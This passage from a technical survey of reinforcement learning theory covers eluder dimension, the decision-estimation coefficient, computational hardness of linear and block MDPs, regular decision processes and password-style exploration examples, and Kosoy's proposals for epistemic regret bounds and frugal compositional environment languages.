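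If the world is only approximately linear, with an error of at most ζ in the rewards and transition probabilities, the bound grows by about ζdHT. In the same example, an error of one part in a thousand would allow a permanent loss of 0.2 per step, so the guarantee remains useful only when the error is very small.

Writing a factored MDP as a linear one can take an enormous number of features. Suppose each of the twenty objects stays in its present condition. This world has a tiny factored description, but each of its 10^20 states leads with certainty to a different next state. Weighted sums of d distributions can produce that many separate outcomes only if d is at least 10^20.

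### How much data a class needs

The number of bits needed to identify a hypothesis is a good guide to how much data a learner needs in prediction, but not when an agent sees only the results of its own actions. Suppose exactly one of a million buttons pays a coin. Specifying that button takes only 20 bits, but an agent has to press about half a million buttons on average to find it.

The eluder dimension, which Russo and Van Roy introduced in 2013, measures this difficulty. It is the length of the longest sequence of actions in which each result could still surprise a learner who has seen the earlier ones. This means that for each action, some two hypotheses agree closely about all the earlier actions but differ by more than a set margin about this one. The eluder dimension is about d, up to logarithmic factors, when rewards are linear in d features, and about a million for the million buttons.

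A small eluder dimension guarantees that an optimistic agent learns quickly, but learning can also be quick when the dimension is large. Suppose we add a button that gives no reward but displays the number of the rewarding button. The longest possible sequence of surprises still has a length of about a million, although a sensible agent can find the rewarding button by pressing the new one once. A more accurate measure has to account for the agent's ability to choose what to try.

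Dylan Foster and colleagues proposed such a measure, the decision-estimation coefficient, in *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* (2021). Let M̄ be the agent's current estimate of the environment, and let γ be a number that sets the value of information. The coefficient is

dec_γ(M̄) = min over p, max over M, of E[regret of π in M − γ · D²(M(π), M̄(π))].

The agent picks a probability distribution p over policies, then an adversary picks the true environment M from the class. The expectation is over policies π drawn from p. D² is the squared Hellinger distance between the outcomes that M and M̄ predict for π. It is 0 if the predictions are identical and 2 if they have no outcome in common. If the coefficient is small, the agent can always act in a way that loses little reward or gives it a lot of information about the true environment.

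Three examples show how it works.

- In the slot machine with payoff rates of 3/4 and 1/4, suppose the current estimate gives both arms a rate of 1/2. The best choice of p is to pull each arm half the time. The regret is then 0.25 per pull and D² is 0.068, so the coefficient reaches zero once γ is about 3.7.
- With a million buttons and an estimate that none of them pays, the best choice is to press a button at random. This almost always costs a coin and reveals nothing, and the coefficient does not reach zero until γ is about 500,000.
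- With the extra button that displays the answer, pressing it costs one coin but gives D² = 2, so γ = 0.5 is enough.

An algorithm that updates M̄ from data and plays the minimizing p in each round has regret of at most about T times the coefficient, plus γ times an estimation term. For a finite class, *Tight Guarantees for Interactive Decision Making with the Decision-Estimation Coefficient* (2023) bounds this term by the logarithm of the number of hypotheses. Foster and colleagues also prove a lower bound that holds for every algorithm, so a suitably small coefficient is necessary and sufficient for learning from little data. The two bounds do not match exactly, partly because the estimation term appears only in the upper bound.

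Neither measure accounts for computation. To find the minimizing p, the agent may have to search every policy and every environment in the class. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore advises readers to treat bounds of this kind as information-theoretic targets and to assess feasibility separately.

### Planning from a short description

Kosoy's limit on planning time is much more restrictive when the MDP is given by a short description than when it is given by a full table. Liberatore (2004) notes in *On Polynomial Sized MDP Succinct Policies* that, for MDPs described by small logical circuits, deciding whether some policy reaches a given expected reward is PSPACE-hard.

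Computing a good policy once, however long it takes, and storing it in the agent may not avoid this difficulty, because the stored policy may have to be enormous, as Liberatore shows. His example uses the satisfiability problem with n switches.

1. The agent repeats one action many times. Each repetition adds a random term such as "switch 4 is on" or "switch 7 is off", and every three terms make up a condition that at least one of them must hold.
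2. The agent then declares that some setting of the switches meets all the conditions, or that none does.
3. The environment sets the switches at random.
4. The declaration "none" always earns 2. The declaration "some" earns 2^(n+1) if the random setting meets every condition, and 1 otherwise.

Declaring "some" earns nearly 3 or more on average if a suitable setting exists, because the environment picks one with probability at least 2^(−n), and only 1 if none exists. An optimal policy must therefore answer the satisfiability problem correctly for every list of conditions. If every such MDP had an optimal policy of polynomial size, then small circuits could solve all problems in NP. The polynomial hierarchy, which is the polynomial-time counterpart of the arithmetical hierarchy, would then collapse to its second level. Most complexity theorists believe that it does not collapse.

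Liberatore's example rules out compact policies that are exactly optimal, but Kosoy asks only for approximately optimal ones. The example has so many random conditions that there is almost never a setting that meets them all, so an agent that always declares "none" is nearly optimal. Allender, Arora and colleagues (2002) construct factored MDPs in which, under a standard assumption, even policies that approximate the optimum poorly have no compact representation. A prior that gives substantial weight to all factored MDPs with short descriptions therefore cannot meet Kosoy's third requirement.

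An environment can be much simpler to describe than the optimal policy for acting in it. Feng and Zhong, in *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning*, construct MDPs whose rules can be represented by very simple circuits but whose optimal policies are NP-complete to compute. They also find cases in which both the rules and the optimal policy are simple but the optimal values are hard to compute. If the aim is to cover many situations with short descriptions, this favours placing a simplicity prior on environments rather than on policies, but the planner must then compute how to act.

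### When linear values are not enough

The linear MDP assumption makes planning feasible, but it restricts every transition probability. A weaker assumption requires only that the value of each state and action under the best policy be linear in d known features. Earlier work showed that the amount of data needed is still polynomial in d, but Kane, Lovett and colleagues (2022) prove in *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Reinforcement Learning* that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn this class of MDPs unless NP = RP, which few theorists expect. RP is the class of problems that a randomized polynomial-time algorithm can solve with errors on one side only.

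Their proof again uses the satisfiability problem, this time with at most one solution. Each state is a setting of the switches and a condition that the setting fails to meet. The agent can flip any one of the three switches in that condition. At least one flip brings it closer to the solution, but the agent can't tell which. It earns a large reward if it reaches the solution. Otherwise, its chance of any reward is so small that a fast algorithm almost certainly never sees one.

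The optimal value of a state depends on its distance from the solution, and Kane and colleagues choose features that make this dependence linear. An agent with unlimited computing time could work out the weights from a moderate amount of data, but a fast agent would have to solve the satisfiability problem. The result holds even though all transitions are deterministic and the agent can query any state, so the difficulty does not come from having to travel to distant states. *Exponential Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Kane, Lovett and colleagues, 2023) strengthens the lower bound to exponential time under a stronger assumption.

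Recent work has begun to study assumptions between these two cases. One of them, linear Bellman completeness, requires that if the agent scores the actions at the next step with any linear formula, the expected best score at that step is also linear in the current features. LSVI-UCB no longer works under this assumption because its exploration bonus is not linear. The known alternative is to search the whole class for the most favourable hypothesis, which is computationally intractable.

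*End-to-End Efficient RL for Linear Bellman Complete MDPs with Deterministic Transitions* (Mhammedi, Rakhlin and Okolo, 2026) avoids both problems when only the starting state and the rewards are random. Its algorithm goes through the episode step by step and finds a small set of policies whose features can be combined to reproduce those of every other policy. Data from these policies are enough to evaluate all the others. *Frozen Policy Iteration* (2026) assumes instead that the value of every policy is linear, and also gives an efficient algorithm for deterministic transitions.

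| What is linear in the known features | Polynomial-time learning |
|---|---|
| Rewards and transition probabilities | Yes |
| One-step planning from any linear scores | Yes if transitions are deterministic or the number of actions is a small constant; otherwise open |
| The value of every policy | Yes if transitions are deterministic; otherwise open |
| Optimal values only | No, unless NP = RP |

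A polynomial amount of data is enough in all four rows, at least when there are few actions. *Polynomial Time Reinforcement Learning in Factored State MDPs with Linear Value Functions* (2021) achieves fast learning in factored MDPs by also assuming that values are linear. The feasible classes found so far restrict how the world changes or how values pass from one step to the next. Assuming only that the optimal values have a simple form is not enough.

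### Exploration can be harder than prediction

These results assume that the agent knows the features, but in a block MDP it has to learn them. The world has a small number of hidden states, but the agent sees rich observations such as camera images. An unknown function, the decoder, maps each observation to its hidden state, and it belongs to a known class. The amount of data needed grows only with the number of hidden states and actions, the length of an episode and the logarithm of the number of possible decoders.

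Neural networks often make good predictions from images even though no theorem guarantees it. In *Exploration is Harder than Prediction*, Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2024) therefore ask whether exploration would be easy if prediction were easy. They prove that exploration can still be hard, assuming that a version of a cryptographic problem called learning parities with noise is hard. In that problem, a secret marks some positions in a string of bits. Each example consists of a random string and an answer to whether the marked positions contain an odd number of ones, but the answer is wrong almost half the time. The task is to find the secret.

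A simplified version of their construction has one hidden bit, which the agent's action can flip. Each observation contains an encrypted copy of the bit and a noisy parity example whose answer is reversed if the bit is 1. Suppose the original answers are right 51% of the time. A learner given labels that reveal the hidden bit can undo the reversals and get examples that are right 51% of the time. An exploring agent lacks these labels. It can cancel the reversals by comparing two observations from the same episode, but this combines their errors, so the result is right only 50.02% of the time. The assumption implies that learning from these noisier examples can take far longer.

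In the full construction, exploration takes longer than prediction by more than any polynomial in the problem's size. Golowich and colleagues also note that the gap disappears when episodes last a single step, when transitions are deterministic, or when the data already cover all the states. The single-step case applies only to problems with the block structure. *On the Hardness of Bandit Learning* (2025) describes a class of reward functions for problems with only one state. Standard learning tasks are easy for this class, but finding the best action is hard unless RP = NP.

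Rohatgi and Foster (2025), in *Necessary and Sufficient Oracles*, show that under a mild condition, efficient exploration in block MDPs is possible if and only if it is feasible to predict a label that depends on the hidden states behind two different observations. If the agent can return to any earlier observation and try again, as a simulator can allow, ordinary prediction from one observation is enough. An agent that lives a single uninterrupted life in the real world can't reset in this way.

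### What the designer has to supply

Large MDPs with few parameters improve on small tables. A linear MDP can have infinitely many states and still allow fast learning and planning. But the bounds assume regular restarts or a finite diameter, which again excludes traps. Nothing in these classes favors simplicity except the choice of structure. Most importantly, someone has to choose the features or factors before learning begins, and that choice supplies much of the knowledge that a general prior was supposed to provide.

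For factored MDPs, the agent could probably learn part of the structure itself. Suppose it did not know which two other objects influence each object in the ring. Each object has 171 possible pairs, so there are about 10^45 ways to choose a pair for all twenty. But the probability of the data has a separate factor for each object, so the agent can compare the 171 pairs one object at a time, for a total of 3,420 candidates. The same kind of shortcut makes context trees tractable.

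The shortcut works only if the agent already knows what the objects are and can observe their conditions. An agent that sees only raw images would first have to find the variables, and would then face the difficulties of block MDPs. Linear MDPs raise a similar problem, because if their features are unknown they become low-rank MDPs, which include block MDPs as a special case. A prior over possible features that favours short descriptions would require little extra data, since the amount needed again grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. But Rohatgi and Foster give cryptographic evidence that ordinary prediction is not enough for efficient exploration in low-rank MDPs, even with resets.

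## Unknown states and hidden passwords

In many worlds, the latest observation does not reveal the current state. For example, an agent that toggles the lamp in the closed box must infer whether the lamp is on from everything it has done since it last looked. Regular decision processes are a natural class of such worlds. Planning in them is as easy as in a small MDP once the agent knows the rules, but learning the rules can be far harder, because a few dozen states are enough to hide a password.

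### States computed from the history

A finite automaton has a fixed number of states and reads a string one symbol at a time. Its current state and the next symbol determine its next state. Ronen Brafman and Giuseppe De Giacomo introduced regular decision processes (RDPs) in 2019. In an RDP, such an automaton reads the agent's history, and its state and the agent's action determine the probabilities of the next observation and reward. The lamp is an RDP whose automaton has two states.

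In an RDP, unlike in a partially observed MDP, an agent that knows the rules can always compute the current state from its history. It can then treat the automaton's states as those of an ordinary MDP and plan by value iteration. *Efficient PAC Reinforcement Learning in Regular Decision Processes* (Ronca and De Giacomo, 2021) proves that a near-optimal policy for this MDP is also near-optimal in the RDP.

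An agent that does not know the automaton has many candidates to consider, since there are 40^160, or about 10^256, ways to connect the states of an automaton that has 40 states and reads four different symbols. Kosoy proposed the same class in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* under the name "unifilar MDPs". She mentions an earlier regret bound for agents that don't know the right representation of the state, but considers it extremely weak for real-world agents because it grows with the number of possible representations.

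### Learning the automaton

Ronca and De Giacomo give a polynomial-time learning guarantee for RDPs, the first as far as they know. They let the agent end an episode at any time and start again. They count only the steps the agent needs to find a near-optimal policy and ignore the reward it loses while learning. Their algorithm has four stages.

1. Act at random, with a small chance of stopping after each action, and record each episode as a string of actions, observations and rewards.
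2. Build an automaton from these strings. Histories lead to different states if what follows them differs by more than chance would explain.
3. Correct for the random choice of actions, which turns the automaton into an MDP.
4. Compute a policy for this MDP by value iteration, and use the automaton to keep track of the state while following it.

The second stage pools all the histories that lead to the same state. An earlier method compared individual histories, which can take exponential time because any particular long history may be extremely rare.

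The number of steps depends on how hard the RDP is to explore, which Ronca and De Giacomo describe with three quantities.

- The reachability ρ is the smallest probability that random actions reach a given state within S steps, where S is the number of states. It leaves out states that random actions can never reach in that time.
- The distinguishability μ measures how different the two most similar states are. For any two states, some continuation has probabilities that differ by at least about μ under random actions.
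- The degree of determinism q is the smallest positive probability of any observation.

If the agent knows S, the expected number of steps is of order

(A · S · B)/(ρ · q) · (1/μ² + S² · B² · A² · R² / ((1 − γ)⁶ · ε²)),

up to logarithms. Here A is the number of actions, B the number of possible combinations of action, observation and reward, R the largest reward, and ε the permitted loss. The discount factor γ sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. If the agent also has to discover S, the bound rises to roughly the fifth power of this expression.

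In an example from the same paper, the agent crosses a grid with two rows, and each column has an enemy in one of its two cells. The probabilities of the enemies' positions swap whenever the agent runs into an enemy, so the agent has to remember whether its number of collisions is odd or even. With ten columns, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and γ = 0.9, this RDP has only 20 states, and random actions reach each of them easily. Yet the guarantee, though polynomial, is far from practical, because the formula gives about 8 × 10^16 steps, before constants and logarithms, to get within a tenth of the largest possible total reward.

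Ronca and De Giacomo also show that every algorithm must depend on all of these quantities, provided that learning parities with noise is hard. To show this for reachability, they use a corridor in which every step has a 50% chance of ending the episode, whatever the agent does. An agent that needs 30 successful steps to reach the far end gets there about once in a billion episodes, and it can find out which action is rewarded only there.

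The example for distinguishability is a world that displays a series of random bits, say 100, and rewards the agent for guessing whether a secret subset of them contains an odd number of ones. The world then shows the correct answer, with occasional errors. An automaton with about 200 states can track whether the count so far is odd or even, and random actions easily reach every state. A few hundred episodes contain enough information to identify the subset, but finding it requires solving the noisy parity problem.

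Later work has made learning more efficient in some cases. In *Tractable Offline Learning of Regular Decision Processes* (2024), Deb, Cipollone and colleagues study an agent that learns from a fixed record of past behaviour. They reduce the memory needed for long planning horizons, and the number of samples needed when the environment is simple in the sense of formal language theory. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret* (2024) measures efficiency by the reward lost during learning, in a related class of environments where an automaton called a reward machine summarizes the past events that matter.

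### The password environment

Kosoy considers the assumption about random actions a useful starting point but clearly too restrictive. A small password game shows why it is too restrictive and why we cannot simply drop it.

The agent sits at a terminal locked with a 20-bit password. At each step it enters a 0 or a 1. After the twentieth digit, the terminal unlocks if the whole entry is correct, and otherwise clears the entry so the agent can try again. While the terminal is unlocked, the agent earns a reward of 1 each time it presses 0, and pressing 1 locks the terminal again. The environment has no traps.

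Suppose first that the terminal shows whether the digits so far are correct. Every failed attempt then reveals at least one digit of the password, so the agent needs at most 21 attempts, or 420 steps. Random typing would still succeed only about once in a million attempts, so the reachability is tiny and the guarantee for RDPs is very weak, even though a sensible agent learns this world quickly.

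Now suppose the terminal shows only the digit the agent just entered and whether the terminal is locked. The agent can do no better than try the passwords one by one. On average it must try about half of the 1,048,576 possible passwords, at 20 steps each. The same automaton describes both versions, since it only has to track how many digits the agent has entered and whether they are all correct.

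| | 20-bit password | 40-bit password |
|---|---|---|
| States of the automaton | 40 | 80 |
| Diameter | 39 | 79 |
| Most steps needed if progress is visible | 420 | 1,640 |
| Average steps needed if progress is hidden | about 10 million | about 22 trillion |

The diameter is small because it measures travel time for an agent that already knows the password. At worst, that agent finishes a wrong entry and then types the right one. The description is also short because it contains only the terminal's rules and the password. Lengthening the password from 20 to 40 bits at most doubles the description length and roughly doubles the diameter, but it multiplies the average time to find the password by two million.

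This rules out the regret bound that Kosoy first considered, K^α · τ^β · T^δ, where K is the description length, τ the diameter and T the number of steps. Until the agent finds the password it earns nothing, while the best policy earns 1 per step almost from the start. If the search takes T steps, the regret is therefore about T. The bound then requires T to be at most K^α · τ^β · T^δ, which we can rearrange as

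T ≤ (K^α · τ^β)^(1/(1 − δ)).

With α = β = 1 and δ = 1/2, the right-hand side is K²τ², which grows by a factor of at most about 16 when K and τ double. Other constants give a different polynomial, but the actual search time is exponential in the password's length. For the same reason, no regret bound for RDPs can be polynomial in the number of states, the number of actions and the diameter.

The agent lacks information that it can only get by trying passwords, so more computation would not help. A simplicity prior hardly helps either. It makes the agent try simple passwords such as twenty zeros first, but fewer than one string in a thousand has a description more than ten bits shorter than the string itself.

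### Passwords in a simplicity prior

A simplicity prior gives worlds with hidden passwords as much total weight as comparable worlds without them, so a designer can't dismiss them as too unusual to matter. Suppose the terminal's rules take 500 bits to state and the password takes n bits. Each complete hypothesis has a weight of about 2^(−500−n), but there are 2^n of them, one for each password, so their total weight is about 2^(−500), however long the password is. A single world with a 500-bit description and no password has the same weight.

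Any short program with room for an arbitrary string produces a family like this. Regret compares the agent with one that knows the true hypothesis, which here includes both the rules and the password. No real agent can match that performance until it has made an exponential number of guesses. But an agent that understands the rules and is trying the passwords in a sensible order has already learned everything that can help it.

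### Structure and random detail

Kosoy addresses this problem by changing the standard of comparison. She starts from the fact that Bayesian regret depends on how we divide the prior into hypotheses, even though the Bayes-optimal policy does not.

With two hypotheses for the original slot machine, one for each arm being better, the greedy agent has a total Bayesian regret of one coin. We could instead describe the same machine with a single hypothesis, in which a fair coin flip at the start determines which arm is better. The greedy policy is the best one for this hypothesis, so the same agent now has no regret. The division into hypotheses separates what the agent must learn, which Kosoy calls epistemic uncertainty, from what counts as chance, which she calls aleatoric uncertainty.

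If we counted everything as chance, the agent would not have to learn anything. Kosoy therefore needs a principled place to draw the line, and she takes it from algorithmic statistics, a field that separates the structure in an object from its random detail. Consider all the ways to produce a string x by running a program p on an input y, where p halts on every input and

|p| + |y| ≤ K(x) + c.

The total length may exceed that of the shortest description of x by at most *c* bits, where *c* is small. The *c*-sophistication of x is the length of the shortest p that meets this condition.

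A million fair coin flips usually have a description length of about a million bits but almost no sophistication, because the program p only has to print its input y. If the coin lands heads three times out of four, we can compress the flips to about 811,000 bits. Then p has to contain the bias and decode the compressed flips, so its length measures the structure. If p didn't have to halt on every input, it could be a universal machine and y could be the shortest program for x, so no string would have much sophistication.

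For the terminal, p contains the rules and y is the password. Kosoy proposes grouping all hypotheses with the same structural part. The rival in the definition of regret then knows the rules but not the password, and the agent can compete with it. The agent never has to compute sophistication, which appears only in the guarantee.

For a single environment, Kosoy hopes for a regret bound of the order

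P^α · 2^(η(K + c − P)) · τ^β · T^δ,

up to logarithms. This is an epistemic regret bound, and she offers it without a proof. The symbols have the following meanings.

- P is the *c*-sophistication of the environment, so it measures the structure the agent has to learn.
- K is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of its whole description.
- c is the slack in the definition of sophistication. Kosoy suggests that log K might be suitable, which is about 10 bits for a 1,000-bit description.
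- K + c − P is the amount of random detail.
- τ is the diameter and T is the number of steps.
- α, β, δ and η are constants, with δ below 1.

The bound grows polynomially with structure but exponentially with random detail. If α = 1, adding 20 bits of rules to an environment with 500 bits of structure raises the permitted regret by 4%. If η = 1, adding 20 random bits to the password multiplies the permitted regret by about a million. If β = 1, the longer diameter also doubles it, and the combined factor of about two million matches the growth from 10 million steps to 22 trillion.

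The exponential factor is too large when random detail is easy to observe. For example, a maze may have 1,000 places where a wall is randomly present or absent. An agent can learn the layout by walking around, but the bound would allow a regret of about 2^1000, which makes the guarantee useless.

Kosoy also proposes a more general version, which seems to deal with mazes better. It bounds the average regret over a distribution on a family of MDPs. P and K then refer to the distribution, which has a short description with little random detail, and the bound gains a factor of D^κ, where D is the dimension of the family and κ is another constant. She leaves open which notion of dimension to use. If D is the eluder dimension, it is at most about 1,000 for the mazes, because every surprise reveals at least one wall, and about a million for the 20-bit passwords, as it is for the million buttons.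 This version would also cover worlds with arbitrary transition probabilities, such as a coin whose bias has infinitely many random digits.

### Seeds as passwords

Kosoy used to think a Solomonoff prior with a time limit could not be the frugal universal prior, because no fast algorithm can match exact Bayesian prediction if pseudorandom generators exist. The password game suggested a way around this obstacle, since predicting a generator's output requires finding its seed, and a seed, like a password, is a random string with no structure to learn. She therefore conjectures that a feasible algorithm might satisfy an epistemic regret bound for the time-limited prior.

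She gives two arguments that generators would not refute the conjecture. The first is that a generator's fixed seed lengthens the environment's description but should not add to the environment's sophistication. For a 128-bit seed and η = 1, the bound would then allow an extra factor of 2^128, or about 3 × 10^38, which is enough to try every seed.

The second argument concerns an environment that draws a new random seed at the start. Its rules are short, and a fast program can produce its observations. But a hypothesis has to give the probability of the next observation after any history, and no fast program can do that without finding the seed. If the time limit applies to computing these probabilities, the environment counts as extremely complex, so the bound on the learner is weak.

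Kosoy thinks that generators may be the only obstacle because, without one-way functions, time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity is easy to compute on average. She admits that this evidence is much weaker because it concerns only the average case, whereas a regret bound of this kind has to hold for every environment.

The conjecture also lacks a precise statement, mainly because nobody has settled what sophistication should mean under a time limit. Suppose a generator takes a billion steps to stretch a 128-bit seed into a million bits. With a limit of ten billion steps, the output can be described as the generator's structure plus 128 random bits. With a limit of a hundred million steps, the generator can't finish, so the same output looks like a million random bits. A definition would have to specify how the limit grows with the length of the history, and whether it applies to producing observations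 or to predicting them. Kosoy's second argument works only if the limit applies to prediction.

Some prediction is feasible even when the data contain hidden seeds. *Learning with Simulators* (Voitovych, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a learner that has to label each item in a sequence yes or no. The items may come from any process that a computer can simulate in polynomial time. The correct labels follow a fixed rule from a class of limited VC dimension, a standard measure of how many different labellings the rules allow. A single algorithm's average regret vanishes under every such process, without the algorithm being told which one generates the items.

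The algorithm draws complete sample sequences from a universal simulator, which covers every process within the time limit, and uses them to choose its labels. It doesn't predict the items themselves, and it never has to make the simulator continue a given sequence, which would be infeasible if one-way functions exist.

The guarantee still requires a very large number of rounds. If the number of samples is polynomial in the number of rounds T, the main term in the bound on average regret is of order K/log T, where K is the time-bounded description length of the process. For K = 100, ignoring constants, this term falls below 0.1 only when T exceeds 2^1000. The number of rounds needed is thus exponential in the length of the whole description, whereas Kosoy's conjecture would limit the exponential dependence to the random part. Voitovych and colleagues also assume that the learner's predictions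 do not affect the data.

Choosing actions can be hard even when there is no secret to find. Suppose the terminal unlocks for any 200-bit entry that a published cryptographic hash function turns into a string beginning with 100 zeros. Such a function scrambles its input so thoroughly that the only known way to find a working entry is to try about 2^100 of them. The rules are short, a fast program can run the terminal, and the diameter is about 400 steps. The environment contains almost no random detail, so the epistemic bound allows no exponential delay. But even an agent that knows the rules perfectly cannot find a working entry in a reasonable time.

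The factored MDPs of Allender and colleagues pose a similar problem, because they have short rules but no compact near-optimal policy. The conjecture therefore seems to need a further restriction for agents that act. Either the prior must exclude worlds where planning is infeasible, or the complexity measure must include the time needed to plan.

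## Languages that build environments from parts

One way to exclude worlds where planning is infeasible is to use a language that cannot describe them. The Solomonoff prior describes worlds as programs, which may run for any length of time or never halt. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* suggests that time limits are a poor remedy because they are unrelated to how a description is built from its parts. Two programs that each meet a limit may together exceed it when one calls the other a million times, and knowing how to act well in two worlds separately may not help in a world that combines them.

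Kosoy therefore proposes looking for a "frugal" compositional language, weaker than programs, in which every permitted way of combining parts keeps planning feasible. A prior could then weight each description by 2 to the power of minus its length. She names three starting points and thinks the right answer may combine several of them.

### Compositional polytope-MDPs

The most concrete of the three, compositional polytope-MDPs, exploits two common features of real problems. Some processes are independent, so a person can plan next month's exercise and research more or less separately. Others run on different timescales, so someone booking a trip to Paris doesn't have to think about the escalator at the airport yet.

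The language relies on a standard way of planning in a small MDP. Suppose an agent follows a fixed policy for a very long time, and let the frequency x(s, a) be the share of steps on which it takes action a in state s. The frequencies are nonnegative and sum to 1, and the agent must enter each state as often as it leaves it. These conditions are linear, so the possible frequencies form a polytope, the higher-dimensional counterpart of a polygon. The average reward is a weighted sum of the frequencies, so finding the best policy means maximizing a linear function over the polytope, which takes polynomial time.

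A description in the language is a list of terms, which come in three kinds. Each term takes polytopes of available actions as inputs and outputs a polytope of long-run frequencies. If a state offers an ordinary list of actions, the input for that state contains every probability distribution over the list.

1. An atomic term is a small MDP, given as a table, in which the agent can get from any state to any other.
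2. A product joins two independent processes. Only one of them moves at a time, and the environment switches between them sufficiently often. The output of the product consists of all pairs of outputs from the two processes.
3. A nested term places fast processes inside the states of a slow one. A linear map converts the frequencies in a fast process into an action of the slow process, and every slow action must be obtainable in this way. On most steps only the fast process moves. When the slow process moves, its action depends on what the agent has done in the fast process since the last slow move.

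The definition does not fix the exact switching rule or rate of slow moves, so a term describes a range of environments. The planning method is accurate in the limit where switching is frequent enough and the timescales are far apart.

Joining twenty independent parts, each with ten states and four actions, into one world takes 19 products. Each product also doubles the number of states because the state must record which side is active, so the world has 10^20 × 2^19 states, or about 5 × 10^25. Planning for it as a single MDP would involve about 2 × 10^26 unknown frequencies. But if the total reward is a weighted sum of the parts' rewards, the agent can maximize each part's reward separately by solving twenty small problems with 40 unknowns each.

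Repetition makes descriptions shorter still, because a term can refer to terms defined earlier. If A is a part with ten states, B is A × A, C is B × B and so on, then twenty products give over a million copies of A. If the copies have the same rewards, they also have the same best policy, and the planner has to find it only once.

Suppose one of the parts is a trip planned on two timescales. In the slow process, which moves about once in 10,000 steps, a traveller is either at home or in Paris. At home, the fast process is a website with a news page and a booking page, and on each step the traveller stays on the current page or switches to the other. Each step earns 1 on the news page and nothing on the booking page. When the slow process moves from home, the probability of going to Paris is the share of time spent on the booking page since the last slow move. In Paris every step earns 3,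 and the next slow move leads home. The planner proceeds in three stages.

1. It considers the website alone and finds the best reward for each possible share p of time on the booking page. Here that reward is 1 − p per step.
2. It uses these values in the slow problem. Staying at home with p = 0 earns an average of 1 forever. With p = 1 the traveller earns nothing at home but alternates between home and Paris, for an average of 1.5. This is the best plan.
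3. It returns to the website and finds a policy with p = 1, which is to go to the booking page and stay there.

The planner never considers individual clicks and the stay in Paris together. The booking page itself earns no reward, and the traveller goes there only because of what it leads to on the slow timescale. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* presents this as a natural way to formalize instrumental values, the values of things that are useful for getting something else. Further levels work the same way. A world with twenty levels and ten states at each level has 10^20 states but needs only about twenty definitions.

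### The price of easy planning

Planning time is polynomial in the length of the description, as Kosoy's third requirement specifies, but only for certain rewards. An atomic term can have any reward that depends on its state and action. The reward of a product must be a weighted sum of the rewards of its parts, with no negative weights. Without this restriction, planning can be NP-hard. Suppose the parts are on-off switches and the agent earns a reward only while their joint setting meets a list of conditions. Each switch is easy to control, but finding a setting that meets all the conditions is the satisfiability problem.

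For a nested term, the best fast reward must be a linear function of the slow action, up to a constant. The website meets this condition because its reward, 1 − p, falls at a constant rate as p grows. Suppose we add a page that shows the news and the booking form side by side, earns 0.8 per step, and counts as half a step of booking. The best reward is still 1 for p = 0 and 0 for p = 1, but for p = 1/2 it is now 0.8 instead of 0.5. The function is no longer linear, so the language excludes this website. The description lists the corners of each input polytope as well as its faces, so a computer can quickly check whether a term meets the conditions.

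The language also has no way to connect parts that interact. A kettle and a toaster on the same fuse are not independent, so a designer would have to merge them into one atomic term with a state for every combination of their states. Factored MDPs allow such connections but are hard to plan in for that reason. Kosoy hopes to add more operations to the language, each of which would have to preserve fast planning. The language cannot express traps either, because the agent must be able to return to every state of an atomic term.

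Nobody has proved a regret bound for this class of environments, even for a learner with unlimited computing time. If the agent knew how the world divides into parts, it could presumably learn each part as a small MDP. The twenty parts above have 7,200 unknown transition probabilities in total, compared with about 10^52 for a full table of the joint states. Finding the division is harder. The agent would have to discover it from its observations, but the language does not yet specify how observations relate to states. Adding that relation would also bring back the problem of hidden passwords, since the terminal with a 20-bit password has only 40 states, so it fits in a single atomic term.

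### String machines

String machines, the second candidate, can describe computations as well as MDPs. They are built from transducers, which are automata that write an output as they read an input. A description of several connected transducers can be much shorter than a description of one large automaton that does the same job. For example, a single automaton that checks whether a long binary sequence repeats with period 20 has to store all twenty symbols of the pattern, so it needs over a million states. A chain of twenty small transducers can do the same check if each one checks a single place in the pattern and passes the sequence on. Each needs only about 60 states, because it has to store only one symbol and the current position in the cycle.

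The name comes from string diagrams, which mathematicians use in category theory to show how components connect. In the general definition, a transducer can read trees and networks as well as sequences, and can add symbols to the beginning of its output as well as the end. A component called a meta-vertex makes the language far more powerful. It takes a string machine and some data as input and runs the machine on the data, so one string machine can build another and then use it.

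In *Time complexity for deterministic string machines*, Cataltepe and Kosoy (2024) use a meta-vertex to recognize palindromes, which no finite automaton can do for words of every length. Each letter of the alphabet has a small transducer that removes that letter from the front of a word, or signals an error if the word begins with another letter. As the machine reads the word, it adds each letter's transducer to the front of a chain. For "noon", the finished chain removes n, o, o and n, in that order. The meta-vertex then runs this chain on the original word, and no letters are left. For "nod", the chain starts with the transducer for d, which finds an n and signals an error.

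If machines can build further machines through unlimited levels, the language can express any computation and has all the problems of programs. A designer can restrict it by limiting the number of levels. Cataltepe and Kosoy conjecture, with a sketch of a proof, that without a meta-vertex, string machines made of finite-state transducers recognize only what ordinary finite automata recognize. If they are right, wiring alone makes descriptions shorter without increasing the range of patterns the machines can recognize.

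Even without a meta-vertex, the data can grow too fast. A chain of 30 transducers that each double their input turns one symbol into a billion. Cataltepe and Kosoy prove that the total amount of data stays polynomial in the number of transducers under three conditions:

- no transducer multiplies its input by more than a fixed factor;
- the amount that each one adds is at most polynomial;
- the number that multiply their input at all grows only with the logarithm of the total.

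In a chain of 1,000 transducers, for example, ten doublers enlarge the data by a factor of only 1,024. The same conditions keep the running time polynomial when a machine builds a chain of transducers and then runs it. There is still no measure of description length for such machines that also reflects how long the machines they build can run.

These results concern deterministic machines and their running time. A prior over realistic environments needs probabilities, and Kosoy's sketch of the probabilistic version contains an error that she thinks can probably be fixed. String machines can describe environments compactly, but *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* leaves planning and learning with them to future research.

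### Infra-Bayesian logic

The third candidate describes a world by a list of logical sentences. It belongs to infra-Bayesianism, a theory of agents that Kosoy developed with Alexander Appel. In this theory, a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions over what will happen, instead of the usual single distribution, and it does not specify which one is correct. For example, under one hypothesis, a lamp might change state at each step with a probability between 0.9 and 1. If the lamp starts off, the probability that it is off again after two steps is then between 0.82 and 1, and the range widens with each further unobserved step.

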